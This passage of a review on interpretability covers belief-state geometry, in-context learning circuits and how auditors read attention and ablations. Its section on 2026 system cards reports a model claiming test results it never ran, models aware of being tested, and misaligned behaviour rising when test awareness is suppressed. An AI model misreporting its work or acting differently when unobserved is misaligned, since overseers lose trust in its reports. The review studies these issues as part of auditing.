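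In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents that influence each other. Each agent is a simple random automaton whose outputs become the other agent's inputs. They proved that an observer can still keep a separate belief about each agent without losing information. If the first agent has three internal states, and the second has three internal states and three possible actions, a joint belief needs 26 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 10 in total.

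In transformers trained on such interactions, linear probes recovered the belief about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's output and the correct prediction for the altered belief, although not every process they tried could be steered this way. They also predicted and found an exception, which can arise when the observer sees only a coarser record of the agents' behaviour. Separate beliefs may then no longer be enough, and the network may need more dimensions.

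Both papers predicted the geometry, including numbers that measurements could easily have contradicted, but neither predicted how attention heads and MLPs compute the separate beliefs.

### Why the constrained update fails on RRXOR

The constrained update predicted an algorithm for Mess3, but it fails on RRXOR (two random bits, then their exclusive or). It computes the correction for each token as if that token were the only one observed, and for RRXOR this correction is exactly zero for every earlier token.

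The source has five hidden states: one at the start of a group of three, two after a first bit of 0 or 1, and two before an exclusive or of 0 or 1. Suppose an observer who does not know where the groups begin sees a single 0. All three positions in a group produce a 0 half the time, so the token gives no information about position. It does raise the probability that the source has just emitted a first bit of 0 from 1/6 to 1/3, and lower the probability that it has just emitted a first bit of 1 from 1/6 to zero. One step later this information is useless, because the second random bit makes the exclusive or equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. In the terms of the Mess3 analysis, the correction lies along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero, so one step of the source erases it.

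Two tokens together do carry information:

| Tokens so far | Start of group | First bit was 0 | First bit was 1 | Next is XOR, 0 | Next is XOR, 1 | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 (exact) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 (exact) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Either (constrained update) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The constrained update gives the same belief in both cases because it uses only the latest token. After every sequence, it predicts the two possible next tokens with equal probability, so its loss is one bit per token. An optimal predictor lowers this to two thirds of a bit on long sequences, since every third token is certain once the grouping is clear.

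In a short follow-up project in 2025, researchers trained a transformer with four layers, four heads per layer and no normalisation on RRXOR. The lowest possible loss was 89% of the network's loss. For pure guessing, the figure would be 67% on long sequences and higher on short ones, so the network still had a good deal to learn. Even so, a regression on the activations of all its layers recovered the arrangement of the 36 belief states. The network must therefore have combined information from earlier tokens, which play no role in the formula.

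Some features of the Mess3 solution appeared anyway. Most heads in the last layer paid less attention to more distant tokens, and the value vectors formed loose clusters, one for each token. But in the Mess3 networks, attention decayed in the first layer, at a rate set by the source. No known property of RRXOR sets the rate here. Attention that fades with distance may be common in trained heads, and if so, it is weak evidence for any particular algorithm.

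A better formula would need terms for combinations of tokens. To find the grouping, a network has to test whether every third bit is the exclusive or of the two before it and keep track of which grouping passes every test. One possible circuit gathers neighbouring tokens in an early attention layer, computes the exclusive or in an MLP, and collects the results in a later attention layer.

Shai and colleagues suggested in 2024 that these beliefs are spread across layers because a network can merge belief states before the last layer without affecting its output, if those states imply the same next-token probabilities. The theory was right about what the network represents, but it does not yet explain the network's algorithm.

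### Predicting which strategy training selects

When several algorithms would reduce the loss, predicting the mechanism requires predicting which one the network will learn. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained on a fixed set of tasks, such as predicting draws from urns with different mixtures of balls. A network can memorise the urns and infer which one the draws come from, or it can estimate the mixture from the draws alone, which also works for new urns.

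Their model treats a network's output as a weighted average of these two strategies. Each strategy's weight depends on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. After fitting three free parameters to some of the runs, the team could predict the outputs of other runs almost perfectly throughout training, without looking at the networks' weights. The model also predicts that the time before memorisation replaces generalisation grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. However, it describes a strategy only by its outputs, and networks with the same outputs may contain different circuits.

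Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, went down to the components. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, each a table of probabilities for moving between ten visible states. A network can memorise the chains or generalise, and it can use either the frequencies of single states or the frequencies of neighbouring pairs. Earlier research had already found all four strategies. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuit behind each:

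| Strategy | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | Averages over the sequence | Not needed | An MLP converts the frequencies |
| Memorise, using single states | Averages over the sequence | Not needed | MLPs retrieve a stored chain |
| Generalise from pairs | Attends to the previous state | Finds earlier occurrences of the current state | The states that followed them |
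| Memorise, using pairs | Attends to the previous state | Averages over the sequence | An MLP retrieves a stored chain |

The third row describes an induction head. In the fourth row, the second attention layer produces a single vector that identifies the chain. When the team moved this vector from a sequence from chain B into one from chain A, the network predicted according to chain B.

With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks went straight to memorising, and with more they formed an induction head. Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race between circuits, in which the first to predict well takes over and weakens the training signal for the other. They tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit learned. Slowing the induction circuit's learning, without changing what the network can compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity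 of the current chain, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold about tenfold. Both changes moved the threshold in the expected direction, so the architecture alone does not determine the mechanism here.

A second threshold does seem to depend on capacity. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, networks first generalise and later memorise. Above that, they should never memorise, because they cannot store and retrieve so many chains. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how sharply the waiting time rises as $K$ increases. In a simplified model, the limit depended mainly on the size of the vector that identifies the chain and on the depth of the MLP that reads it.

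Gibson and colleagues also predicted when the induction head should appear. Each of its two layers is of little use without the other, so at first only weak regularities in the data favour learning either one. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which favours attention to the previous state. They used these regularities to derive a waiting time before the head appears, proportional to $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$. Doubling the length from 512 to 1,024 should therefore make the wait about 1.8 times as long. The measured times followed this rule in a simplified attention-only model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. The rule holds for plain gradient descent, but more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings introduce effects that the theory does not cover.

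### Belief states in off-the-shelf language models

Researchers tested all these networks on the kind of data used to train them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six ordinary language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted the language models with sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, written as 20,000 letters separated by spaces. Three of the four families of hidden Markov models were new, so their sequences are unlikely to have been in the training data. The team could calculate the target geometry for each hidden Markov model before looking at any activations.

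Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the source. When the team shuffled the beliefs among positions, the fit almost disappeared. A harder control, using sequences in which each token depended at most on the one before it, also gave high values for most sources, so a high $R^2$ is weaker evidence than it seems. The real sequences still gave higher values for most sources. For two of the new families, the activations also held belief information that the next-token probabilities could not account for. Mess3 cannot provide this evidence, because its beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent.

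The beliefs also affected the output. Balcells and colleagues altered the belief subspace at the last ten positions to represent a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions shifted to those of the new belief, often with about the same accuracy as an unaltered model. For the sources the researchers selected, the theory therefore correctly predicted what large models represent and the approximate geometry of those representations.

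The algorithm is less clear. For a typical source, Qwen3.5-9B predicted only about as well as a method that uses the last three to five tokens. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 12 language models with several known algorithms on 75 hidden Markov models, and no algorithm matched the models in every setting. They then altered activations in Qwen-3-1.7B to match the internal quantities of each candidate algorithm. The most effective candidate was an n-gram predictor, which uses only the last few tokens and learns from the prompt how to weigh them. They conclude that language models do not perform the optimal step-by-step belief updates.

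The two teams may be describing the same computation at different levels, although their conclusions sound opposed. Balcells and colleagues describe their models as approximating optimal Bayesian prediction. In a source where the influence of earlier tokens fades quickly, a belief calculated from the last few tokens is close to one calculated from the whole sequence, so an n-gram algorithm can produce much of the belief geometry.

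Dai and colleagues also trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on a single source with three hidden states. The transformer's output weights closely matched those of the best linear predictor over the last eight tokens, which is a detailed match at the level of the algorithm. The constrained update is closely related to such a predictor because it also adds up a separate contribution from each recent token.

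Their interventions also show that decoding beliefs with a probe does not establish that those beliefs affect the output as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sources poorly, the correct beliefs were easy to decode, but replacing the entire residual vector at a position with one from another sequence did not shift the output as expected. In Qwen-3-1.7B, the beliefs were also decodable in early layers, before they had any such effect.

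### Choosing the number of heads from the data

A more modest goal is to predict how many components a network needs. In *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) tried to choose the number of heads from the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which token representations vary. They compressed DistilBERT's representations of Wikipedia text and counted the dimensions that the compressed version used, which gave an estimate of 9.2.

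They then trained four-layer transformers with 10 and with 32 heads per layer, using ten random seeds for each:

| Task | 10 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the sentiment of a sentence | 82.13% | 81.95% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 70.47% | 70.37% |

On both tasks the two models were statistically equivalent within one percentage point, although the smaller one had 69% fewer attention parameters. The paraphrase result adds little, because a model that always gives the more common answer scores 68.4%.

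The experiment shows that 10 heads are enough for these tasks, but not that 9.2 is the right estimate. Boya and colleagues tested no other number of heads, and four might have done as well. The estimate also ranged from about 5 to 34 depending on a setting of the compression method, which they chose by a fixed rule. It is weaker evidence of prediction because they chose 10 heads using an early version of the method that had a programming error, and only later obtained the corrected estimate of 9.2. They report all this and decline to generalise from two small tasks. They have no theory that links the intrinsic dimension to the number of heads, and even a correct number would not show what each head does.

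### When the same computation has several circuits

A prediction of which components will implement a mechanism may have no single right answer. The 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for copying tokens had different connections but were largely interchangeable. The researchers' search method removes connections one at a time, and if two connections can do the same job, a small difference in the input can determine which one remains.

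This conclusion depends on whether the test can detect different mechanisms when they exist. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the network to copy a token from the prompt, and another required it to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the networks used different groups of components for the two rules, and in these networks the search found circuits that differed in both function and structure. The test can still miss very small differences, and it does not cover specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

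When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that the search rejected. A prediction that names the right heads could therefore appear to succeed even if it is wrong about how they connect. In the copying experiments, keeping these rejected connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Different random seeds can also lead to different algorithms. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with the same architecture and distribution of training data on 94 chains, at the threshold between memorising and generalising. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, with few cases in between. Here a theory can at best predict the probability of each outcome.

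A correct prediction of behaviour may not identify the mechanism. Gibson and colleagues found that the circuit their networks normally used for memorising, which averages over a sequence, can also generalise optimally to new chains. To do this, it needs enough different training chains, a strong enough MLP, and a vector with about as many dimensions as a chain has transition probabilities, which is 100 for ten states. An induction head has much weaker requirements, so it is the more likely solution, but the two could not be distinguished from their outputs alone.

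### Missing theory or several solutions?

A failed prediction can mean that the theory is incomplete or that training can reach several solutions. Training the same network from many seeds helps distinguish these explanations. If the networks all learn the same mechanism but not the predicted one, the theory has missed something. If they learn different mechanisms, the prediction was too specific and should either give probabilities or describe the mechanism in less detail. The dispute over Clock and Pizza shows that whether two networks count as having the same mechanism can depend on the level of detail.

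On RRXOR the theory is clearly incomplete, because a network that followed the constrained update would do no better than guessing, whatever its seed. There may also be several solutions, since the belief information is spread over four layers with four heads each, and different networks might divide the computation among them differently. A better formula for the whole computation would not necessarily show which part each layer performs.

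Some differences between seeds don't affect how the network behaves. If two heads in a layer swap all their weights, the network computes exactly the same function, so no theory can predict which head will be the positive one. A theory can still predict that the layer will contain one head of each sign. But near Gibson and colleagues' first threshold, different seeds produce networks that behave differently on new chains, and a useful theory has to cover both outcomes.

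### Why natural text is harder

Every successful prediction of belief geometry began with a source whose transition probabilities the researchers knew. No one can write down these probabilities for natural text. As Shai and colleagues note, a generalised hidden Markov model can describe any distribution over sequences, so the theory applies to text in principle. But that model may need an enormous or infinite number of states, and without it researchers have no target geometry to compare with the activations.

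The same text can also be described in many ways. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any process with two streams of observations can be described as two agents interacting in feedback, whether or not two agents produced it. We therefore cannot infer from such a description which parts a trained network will separate. Their result on coarser records is a further obstacle, since text records only part of what its writers know and do.

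A language model's predictions on text may be far from optimal. If so, the optimal beliefs would be the wrong target. The n-gram results suggest that this happens even with some simple sources, where a longer memory would have reduced the loss.

Researchers can still predict some geometry from statistics they can count directly. For example, the circle of months in the toy model trained on Wikipedia follows from how often the months' names appear together. Researchers can make these counts without knowing what generated the text, but the counts predict only how a few concepts are arranged, not the algorithm that uses them.

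## Consequences for interpreting and auditing larger models

An audit examines a model's internals to check what the model computes or what goals it has learned, though some developers also use the word for tests of behaviour alone. Auditors of large models rarely have a theory that predicts the mechanisms, so they have to infer them from activations and from the effects of changing parts of the model. Architectural constraints make some of these inferences unreliable.

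### Reading an attention map

An attention map shows how much each position attends to every other position, but a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. In the earlier example of an attention sink, the start token received 97% of the weight but had a value of length 0.02, so it added a vector of length 0.019. "The" received 1% of the weight but had a value of length 2, so it added a vector of about the same length, 0.02. Multiplying each weight by the length of the value gives a better estimate of a position's influence than the weight alone, and the length of the head's whole update shows whether the head is idle at that position.

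A head that is idle on some inputs can still be part of a mechanism. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in a small model trained on Python code that helps decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its query grows with the estimated nesting depth. In a flat list, the attention sink has the highest score and the head adds almost nothing. In a nested list, other tokens outscore the sink and the head's output indicates that two brackets are needed. Removing the head would do little on flat lists, so an auditor who tested only those would miss its function.

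A head with an even attention map can still be selective. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) stripped a small model down to the parts needed to choose between "he" and "she" after a name. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model. In the stripped version, it attended equally to every token but still moved information only from the name, because its remaining values were close to zero at all other tokens. Selection had moved from the QK circuit to the OV circuit.

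### Removing heads that oppose each other

Suppose head A raises the logit of the correct answer by 3, relative to the best wrong answer, and head B lowers it by 2. The rest of the model raises it by 0.5. The model answers correctly if the total is positive.

| Heads removed | Total | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – | Correct |
| A | −1.5 | −3 | Wrong |
| B | 3.5 | +2 | Correct |
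| A and B | 0.5 | −1 | Correct |

Removing both heads shows that together they add 1, which the model doesn't need on this input, but A seems indispensable and B seems harmful when each is removed alone.

The in-context regression models have this structure. In the small example with the rule $y=3x$, the positive head contributed 13.5 and the negative head −16.5, for a prediction of about −3. Removing either head alone would make the prediction wrong by more than 13, while removing both would make it zero, which is wrong by only 3. Mean ablation would not help, because the coefficients in that task are positive as often as negative, so each head's average update over many prompts is zero.

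A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, too many to test carefully one by one. In both the small Mess3 and regression networks, the opposed heads wrote in opposite directions, so an auditor could start by comparing OV circuits, then test the most nearly opposite pairs by removing both heads together.

### Tracing attention through features

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others while a model processed one prompt. Anthropic's early graphs held the attention weights fixed, so they didn't show why the heads attended where they did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku read about "Aunt Sally" and later completed "Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed that the information came from the first "Sally", but not how the model found it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added two calculations to explain where heads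 attend.

One explains the attention scores. Sparse autoencoders write the vectors at the destination and the source as sums of features, $x_d\approx\sum_i a_i f_i$ and $x_s\approx\sum_j b_j f_j$, where $f_i$ is a feature's direction and $a_i$ or $b_j$ is its strength. The dot product of query and key then splits into one term for each pair of features:

$$q_d\cdot k_s\approx\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\;f_i^{\mathsf T}\,W_Q^{\mathsf T}W_K\,f_j.$$

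There are also terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

The other calculation shows how much each head $h$ contributes to the connection between a source feature and a destination feature in the next layer. For features with directions $f_s$ and $f_d$ and strengths $a_s$ and $a_d$, this head loading is

$$a_s\,a_d\,\big(f_d^{\mathsf T}\,W_O^hW_V^h\,f_s\big)\,A^h_{d,s}.$$

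A head's loading is its attention weight multiplied by what the head moves, so an idle head has a small loading even if it attends strongly to an attention sink. Loadings also keep their signs. If heads A and B were in the same layer and served the same connection, an auditor would see loadings of +3 and −2 side by side.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for names of aunts and uncles in only the QK circuits of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names instead. They had to alter 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, probably because later heads otherwise compensate. Changing a single head can therefore understate its importance if other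 heads can take over its role. It can also overstate the head's importance if another head opposes it.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence of the mechanism one might expect, in which the model works out a banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

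The QK circuits' eigenvalues were mostly positive in the matching heads and mostly negative in the mismatching heads. The QK circuits in the regression models also had opposite signs, but this resemblance does not show that softmax caused the split in the language model. The language model may benefit from separate evidence for true and false statements regardless of its attention function.

The method explains scores better than it explains attention. A pair of features that adds 4 to the score of every source leaves the attention weights unchanged, although it would rank near the top of the list of feature pairs for any one source. An auditor has to compare the lists for several positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter. Their examples also leave out the effect of position, which matters when several earlier names would fit. In a multiple-choice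 example, they found that the model attends to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but the autoencoders' reconstruction errors hid most of how the model decides which answer is correct.

Gao and colleagues add that head loadings are usually spread over many heads, so the result is rarely a simple circuit. They attribute this spread to superposition. Kamath and colleagues considered multi-token transcoders, which group heads by what they move, but found that errors built up across layers.

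Later methods change either the units that make up a circuit or the way the circuit is found. ACC++ (Franco and colleagues, 2026), as described by Bayat Makou and colleagues, decomposes the QK matrices and traces a circuit in a single run of the model, without replacing activations. Its circuits for one well-known task fell into families that depended on the wording of the prompt, so a circuit found with one template may not apply to another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through individual MLP neurons and reports that they are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Using neurons avoids reconstruction error in the MLPs, but it doesn't help explain why a head attends to a position.

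### When the design changes

An auditor who learned to recognise idle heads in a Llama model would look for large weights on the first token. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, that would miss them, because the spare attention goes to a learned number in the softmax denominator. An idle head's weights instead sum to much less than one, and software that rescales each row to sum to one would hide this. In the first worked example, adding one to the denominator gave weights of 0.042 and 0.114 at "cat". Rescaled, these become 0.269 and 0.731, the same as in ordinary softmax, although the head is mostly off. In a model with gated attention, the attention map may look normal even when a head is idle, so the auditor has to record the gate as well.

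Tests for extreme activations have the same problem. When Qiu and colleagues replaced softmax attention with linear attention in a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 510. A search for values above 1,000 would find none, even though the model still had residual sinks, which are dimensions whose activations are large at nearly every token.

Residual sinks can also distort comparisons between activations. The vectors (10, 2, −1, 1) and (10, −2, 1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.89. If the next RMSNorm has a gain of zero for the first entry, the block receives two vectors that point in opposite directions. An auditor should therefore apply the normalisation and its gains before comparing vectors.

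These are the facts about a design to establish first:

| Architectural fact | Consequence for the audit |
|---|---|
| Which layers use softmax attention | Other layers may have no positive weights summing to one, so their maps need a different reading |
| Whether there is a start token, a learned sink or a gate | Idle heads show up as weight on a token, missing weight or a closed gate |
| Whether attention weights can be negative | In differential attention, a head may attend to a token in order to subtract it |
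| Whether heads share keys and values | Changing one key in Llama-3.1 8B affects four heads |
| How the model encodes position | With rotated queries and keys, the same two features give different scores at different distances |
| Where the normalisation sits, and its gains | Large dimensions may hardly reach the next block, and removing one component rescales the others |
| How many residual streams there are | A probe on one stream may miss information in another |

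People outside the developer often cannot get these facts. The news article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the architecture and parameter count of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Outside evaluators may also lack access to the activations. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research, the independent evaluator METR (2026) relied on access through an interface and information from Anthropic.

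### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can restrict a model during training so that its mechanisms are simpler, rather than interpreting a finished model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every matrix, keeping fewer as training progressed. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many dimensions.

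The circuit for a task is what remains after removing as many parts as possible while keeping the loss low, with each removed part replaced by its average activation. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies a value whose sign gives the mark's type.

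The circuit for nested lists led to a prediction about other models. Before the head that uses a sink as a threshold, another head attends equally to all tokens and averages a signal present at each opening bracket. Because the attention weights sum to one, this average measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets, not their number. Two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, while two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. An auditor could test any softmax model for this error, although the architecture does not force it, since a network could also estimate the length of the text and correct for it.

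Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones to perform equally well, both in training and in use. Setting more of a model's weights to zero, while keeping the total number fixed, makes the model easier to interpret but worsens its predictions. Larger sparse models can improve both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match frontier models, so they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark, though a second example worked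 less well.

Even a very sparse model is far from fully readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights one at a time and had a language model write a rule for when each weight matters. They accepted a rule only if it also held on new text. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had an accepted rule, compared with 0.4% in the dense model Pythia-70m.

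Small circuits can also be misleading. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the circuit search can construct a mechanism the model does not use. On a nonsense version of the pronoun task, where the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. In another task, the full model had 81% accuracy on a type of prompt left out of the search, but many extracted circuits failed on it almost completely.

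Normalisation is one reason pruning can make a small contribution look decisive. Suppose the final residual vector is (0.5, 3, −2, 1) and only the first entry supports the correct answer. RMSNorm turns that entry into 0.26, but if pruning removes the other entries, RMSNorm turns it into 2. When Drori kept the original normalisation scale, the circuits needed to reach the same loss were much larger. A commenter on Drori's post adds that a search can reach almost any result by removing sets of parts that cancel in just the right way, and suggests testing a circuit against random or deliberately difficult choices of what else to remove.

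### Interpretability in the system cards of 2026

Developers already use interpretability before releasing models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic used attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a finding that suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. The model may behave worse when it does not classify a situation as a test, or the same representation may be part of how it detects misuse.

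Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a different tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at one token into a description in words. An AI investigator used it to look for differences between what the model wrote and what its activations represented, mostly in conversations that monitoring had flagged. In one case, the model wrote that a new game strategy had won in its test runs, though it could not run code. The description of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another, the model gave good emotional support over a long simulated conversation while its activations represented the exchange as a graded exercise. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

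The game example is convincing because the transcript independently shows that the model could not have run anything. In other cases, such descriptions, like probes, do not show that the information affected the output. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge model score how strongly the readouts connected awareness of a test to a particular choice. The score was high in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Measuring that effect would require changing the representation and comparing the results, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

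In all these cases, the investigators started from transcripts and activations, not from a prediction about what the architecture would lead the model to learn. The theories in earlier sections would have helped them little, since none predicts how a model represents being tested.

### Toy models as tests of the tools

A sceptic can go further and argue that the limits found in toy models hardly matter in frontier models. The toy models have one task and few heads, while a large model has many heads and layers that can work around each limit. The process that generated its data is also unknown. Gao and colleagues themselves say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

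Toy models with known mechanisms are also useful for testing interpretability tools, because an auditor cannot check whether a tool has found the true mechanism in a frontier model. The regression model with two tasks and three heads would be a good test. A tool that reports a separate function for each of the three heads is wrong, and there is little reason to trust it on a model with thousands of heads.

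Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran this kind of test on natural language by training a five-layer transformer on children's stories, with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP active at a time. The neurons were much easier to describe than those of a dense model with the same loss, though the MLPs had to be eight times as wide. The researchers then used the neurons as ground truth to test how well two tools could recover the vectors that they write. A transcoder, which is trained to imitate the whole MLP, found vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true ones. A sparse autoencoder, which is given only the MLP's output, reached 0.47.

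The ranking held for other sparsity settings and for several variants of the tools. The comparison used MLP outputs, so it did not directly test the autoencoders that Kamath and colleagues train on the residual stream. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because Korznikov and colleagues gave both tools the true number of neurons and the true number active at once. An auditor of a large model knows neither number, and would need evidence that a tool still works when both are set incorrectly.
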